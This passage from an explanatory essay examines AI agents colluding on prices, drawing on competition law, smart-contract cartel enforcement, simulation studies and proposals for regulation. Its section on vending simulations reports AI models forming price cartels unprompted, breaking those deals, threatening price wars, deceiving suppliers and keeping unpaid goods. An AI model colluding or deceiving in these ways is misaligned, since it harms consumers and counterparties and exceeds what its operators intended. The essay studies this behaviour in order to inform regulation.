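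An agreement between competitors can also help outsiders. In FRAIL, the financial simulation by Fu and colleagues, depositors, lenders or backers could form a coalition and commit their money. The bank, borrower or founder was not a member, but its average score rose from 0.345 without commitments to 0.668 with coalitions. A ban on all contracts between competitors would therefore be too broad.

### Why cartel members can't sue each other

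Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and makes them automatically void. It exempts some agreements that improve production or distribution, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act makes price-fixing a crime, and judges won't enforce a price-fixing agreement.

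The first seller therefore can't sue for the $1,500 if the second cuts its price to $10. Since the fine can't be collected, it deters neither seller, and both have a reason to return to $10. Unreliable enforcement hurts an honest buyer of data, but here it protects the public. Without an enforceable fine, a cartel has to rely on informal threats, such as a price war against any member that cheats.

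Neither law prohibits high prices as such. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), both require evidence of an agreement or "concerted practice", and no jurisdiction has punished learning algorithms that arrived at high prices independently. A contract signed by two agents is such evidence. Their companies would probably be liable even if no employee knew about the contract, since the usual attribution rules treat the agents' messages as the companies' own.

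### Collecting the fine automatically

The sellers could avoid the courts by each depositing $1,500 in a smart contract that checks the prices on both websites. If one seller's price fell below $20, the program would pay that seller's deposit to the other. This contract is easier to automate than many honest ones because it depends only on prices that both sellers publish.

According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argued in 2019 that a smart contract could record any sale below a cartel's agreed price and punish the seller, and that no member could change the rules afterwards. Judges' refusal to get involved might even favour the cartel. Under a traditional American rule, they help neither party to an illegal bargain, so a seller that lost its deposit for cutting prices might not get it back.

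However, automatic enforcement leaves records, and colluders can still betray each other. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) examines a client that gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. The companies could save money by agreeing on a false answer and use a secret "Colluder's Contract" to punish whichever of them broke the agreement. To prevent this, the paper proposes requiring a deposit from each company and offering a separate contract to one that reports the other. The informer still submits the agreed false answer, so it doesn't breach the secret contract and can't be punished under it. Running each of these contracts on Ethereum cost less than $1 at the time.

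Competition authorities similarly waive fines for the first cartel member to confess. A data seller could keep charging $20, protect its deposit and send the authority a copy of the program.

### Do AI agents form cartels?

Some AI agents have formed cartels in simulations without being told to, though they often broke their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms.

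GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14. According to Inc. Russia, Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the cartel agreement first, it then complained to the simulated management and demanded that management enforce the agreement by intervening, fining the rival or disqualifying it. The management accepted complaints but never acted on any.

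Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs. It also broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. The models knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers regard the test as a set of observations that is too limited to rank the models confidently.

Collusion varies between versions of the same model. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with competitors to raise its main drinks prices, raised them by about 34%, and often threatened a price war against any competitor that undercut it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion among those three newer models in four games. All three deceived suppliers, though, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

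High prices alone don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for enforcement by copying a simulated market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. If both sellers charge 1.81, for example, the test lowers one price to 1.63 and compares the other seller's next price with its price in the original market. A seller that only maximises its current profit would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of the other seller's cut, so only a larger reduction counts as punishment.

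Only one of the nine language-model pricing agents that worked from prompts alone punished a forced price cut. Several others charged high prices because they followed a fixed rule or anchored on the size of the numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu also trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each version played against a copy of itself, both earned about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. The first ignored a forced price cut, while the second matched it in full. The second kind of training produced enforcement in only four of nine runs.

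These cases need different remedies. If a contract keeps prices high, voiding it or seizing the deposits should lower prices. If the agents charge too much and don't react, there is no contract to void, but a new seller can undercut them and take their customers.

AI sellers may also compete harder than people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested AI sellers who, like car mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. Most AI sellers charged 2.7 to 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people, and customers kept more of the gain in all but two conditions.

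### Who gets the gain

A contract that harms no outsider can still be very one-sided. In the formal model, the proposer makes the only offer, so it can keep the whole gain and leave the others no better off than if they had refused.

Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want fairer results limit the transfers, and warn that this may reduce the total. The effect depends on which transfers the limit covers, as the table shows for the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent gets −2 without a contract:

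| Limit | What happens | Proposer, other agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proposer charges a signing fee of 1 | 0, −2 |
| No signing fee | The proposer requires a payment of 1 when both cooperate, and a fine of 2.5 for defecting | 0, −2 |
| No transfer above 0.5 | The fine is too small, so both defect | −2, −2 |
| No signing fee, and no other transfer above 1.2 | Both cooperate, and the proposer can take slightly less than 0.2 | About −0.8, −1.2 |

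Banning the signing fee achieves nothing by itself, because the proposer can charge the same amount under another name. A low limit on all transfers destroys the agreement. The last rule works well, but only because its designer knows that an agent gains exactly 1 by defecting. A regulator would seldom know the equivalent figure for a real market.

European consumer law mostly avoids this problem by leaving prices alone and examining the other terms. Under Directive 93/13, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) notes that unfair terms don't bind the consumer and that sellers must write their terms in plain language. Suppose a household's agent accepts broadband at €30 a month with a €400 charge for leaving. A court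 could strike out the charge and keep the rest of the contract, but it generally couldn't reduce the €30 if the seller had stated the price clearly.

Negotiation between agents might weaken this protection. If the household's agent haggled over the leaving charge, the seller could argue that the parties had negotiated it individually, which would put it outside the directive. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has no exception for individually negotiated terms, and the EU could remove its own.

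Personalised pricing makes a seller more like the proposer in the model. A human shopkeeper doesn't know the most each customer would pay, so most customers keep some of the gain. A seller's agent might infer from a household's past purchases that it would pay up to €55 for broadband, and charge €54. EU law requires online sellers to tell consumers if automated decision-making has personalised the price. The household may never read the notice, but its agent could respond by asking five other companies for quotes. If one offers €32, refusing the first offer becomes more attractive, so the first seller has to offer a better deal. This protection fails if the sellers have formed a cartel.

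### Rules for digital assistants

A consumer's agent may also serve someone else. Suppose a broadband company pays the agent's supplier €40 for each new customer, and the agent recommends that company's €30-a-month plan over an equally good one at €25. Both companies gain from their agreement, while the consumer pays €60 more a year.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) presents 25 articles of model rules for digital assistants. The rules cover the contract between the consumer and the assistant's supplier, and the contracts the assistant helps to make. They are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

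The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main protections. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a contract, object to it or opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest, such as the €40 commission, and require a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant acts in a way people could not reasonably expect.

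Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether this is fair to traders. A shop that ships 40 litres of paint to a household that wanted four may have had no way to spot the error. She and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, also worried that heavy duties on suppliers might discourage innovation. The rules include a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties. If that chapter covers the shop's loss, the supplier would bear it. That seems better than leaving the loss with the household or the shop, because the supplier is best placed to correct the assistant.

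### Who should prevent harmful agreements?

Researchers disagree about whether to check agents and contracts in advance, punish the companies that use them, or hold marketplaces responsible. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning algorithm designs that facilitate collusion, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a position paper's proposal to certify AI agents before they make market decisions. Tran and Yu's test could be part of that certification. But a certificate might soon become outdated, since a new prompt or further training can change how an agent responds to rivals.

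Checking every contract would be harder still. Until 2004, companies that wanted an exemption for a restrictive agreement had to notify the European Commission, which received tens of thousands of notifications in the early years and could not keep up. AI agents could produce that many contracts in an afternoon. A simple filter might block contracts between competitors that tie a payment to either one's prices, but they could divide customers or products between themselves instead. Claude Opus 5 tried to divide the market by product in the vending simulation.

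Liability makes it unnecessary to review harmless contracts. In the weather-data example, the 400 remaining buyers could claim the $4,000 they overpaid. The sellers gained $2,000, so ordinary damages deter them only if the buyers have more than a 50% chance of recovering the money. American law triples the damages to $12,000, which lowers the threshold to one in six. But the buyers must still prove there was an agreement, so liability doesn't cover agents that keep prices high without one.

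The threat of liability should at least encourage companies to instruct their agents not to collude, though the evidence that such instructions work is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that they pushed prices 29% below the competitive level in a market with two patient sellers. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement in simulated markets where two firms chose how much of several products to sell.

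Enforcement by the marketplace worked in the experimental markets. A program compared public market results with a published list of violations and applied the listed penalties, but let the agents choose their own quantities. Severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6%. This is the best experimental support for putting duties on platforms, which can see every seller's prices and act at once without first proving that the agents made an agreement.

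A real platform may have less incentive to stop a cartel than the researchers' program did. With a 10% commission, it would earn $800 from the weather-data cartel but only $600 from honest competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that independently learn complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases. A duty to police prices therefore needs outside checks and penalties for platforms that ignore it.

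A marketplace also cannot see deposits that its sellers have made elsewhere. Escrow companies could refuse to hold money for competitors if its release depends on what those competitors charge the public. EU law already gives them a reason to refuse. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for chemical cartels even though it did not sell the chemicals itself. An escrow company that knowingly held a cartel's deposits would also risk being fined. If a program on a public blockchain held the deposits instead, there would be no escrow company to fine, so the authorities would have to pursue the sellers.
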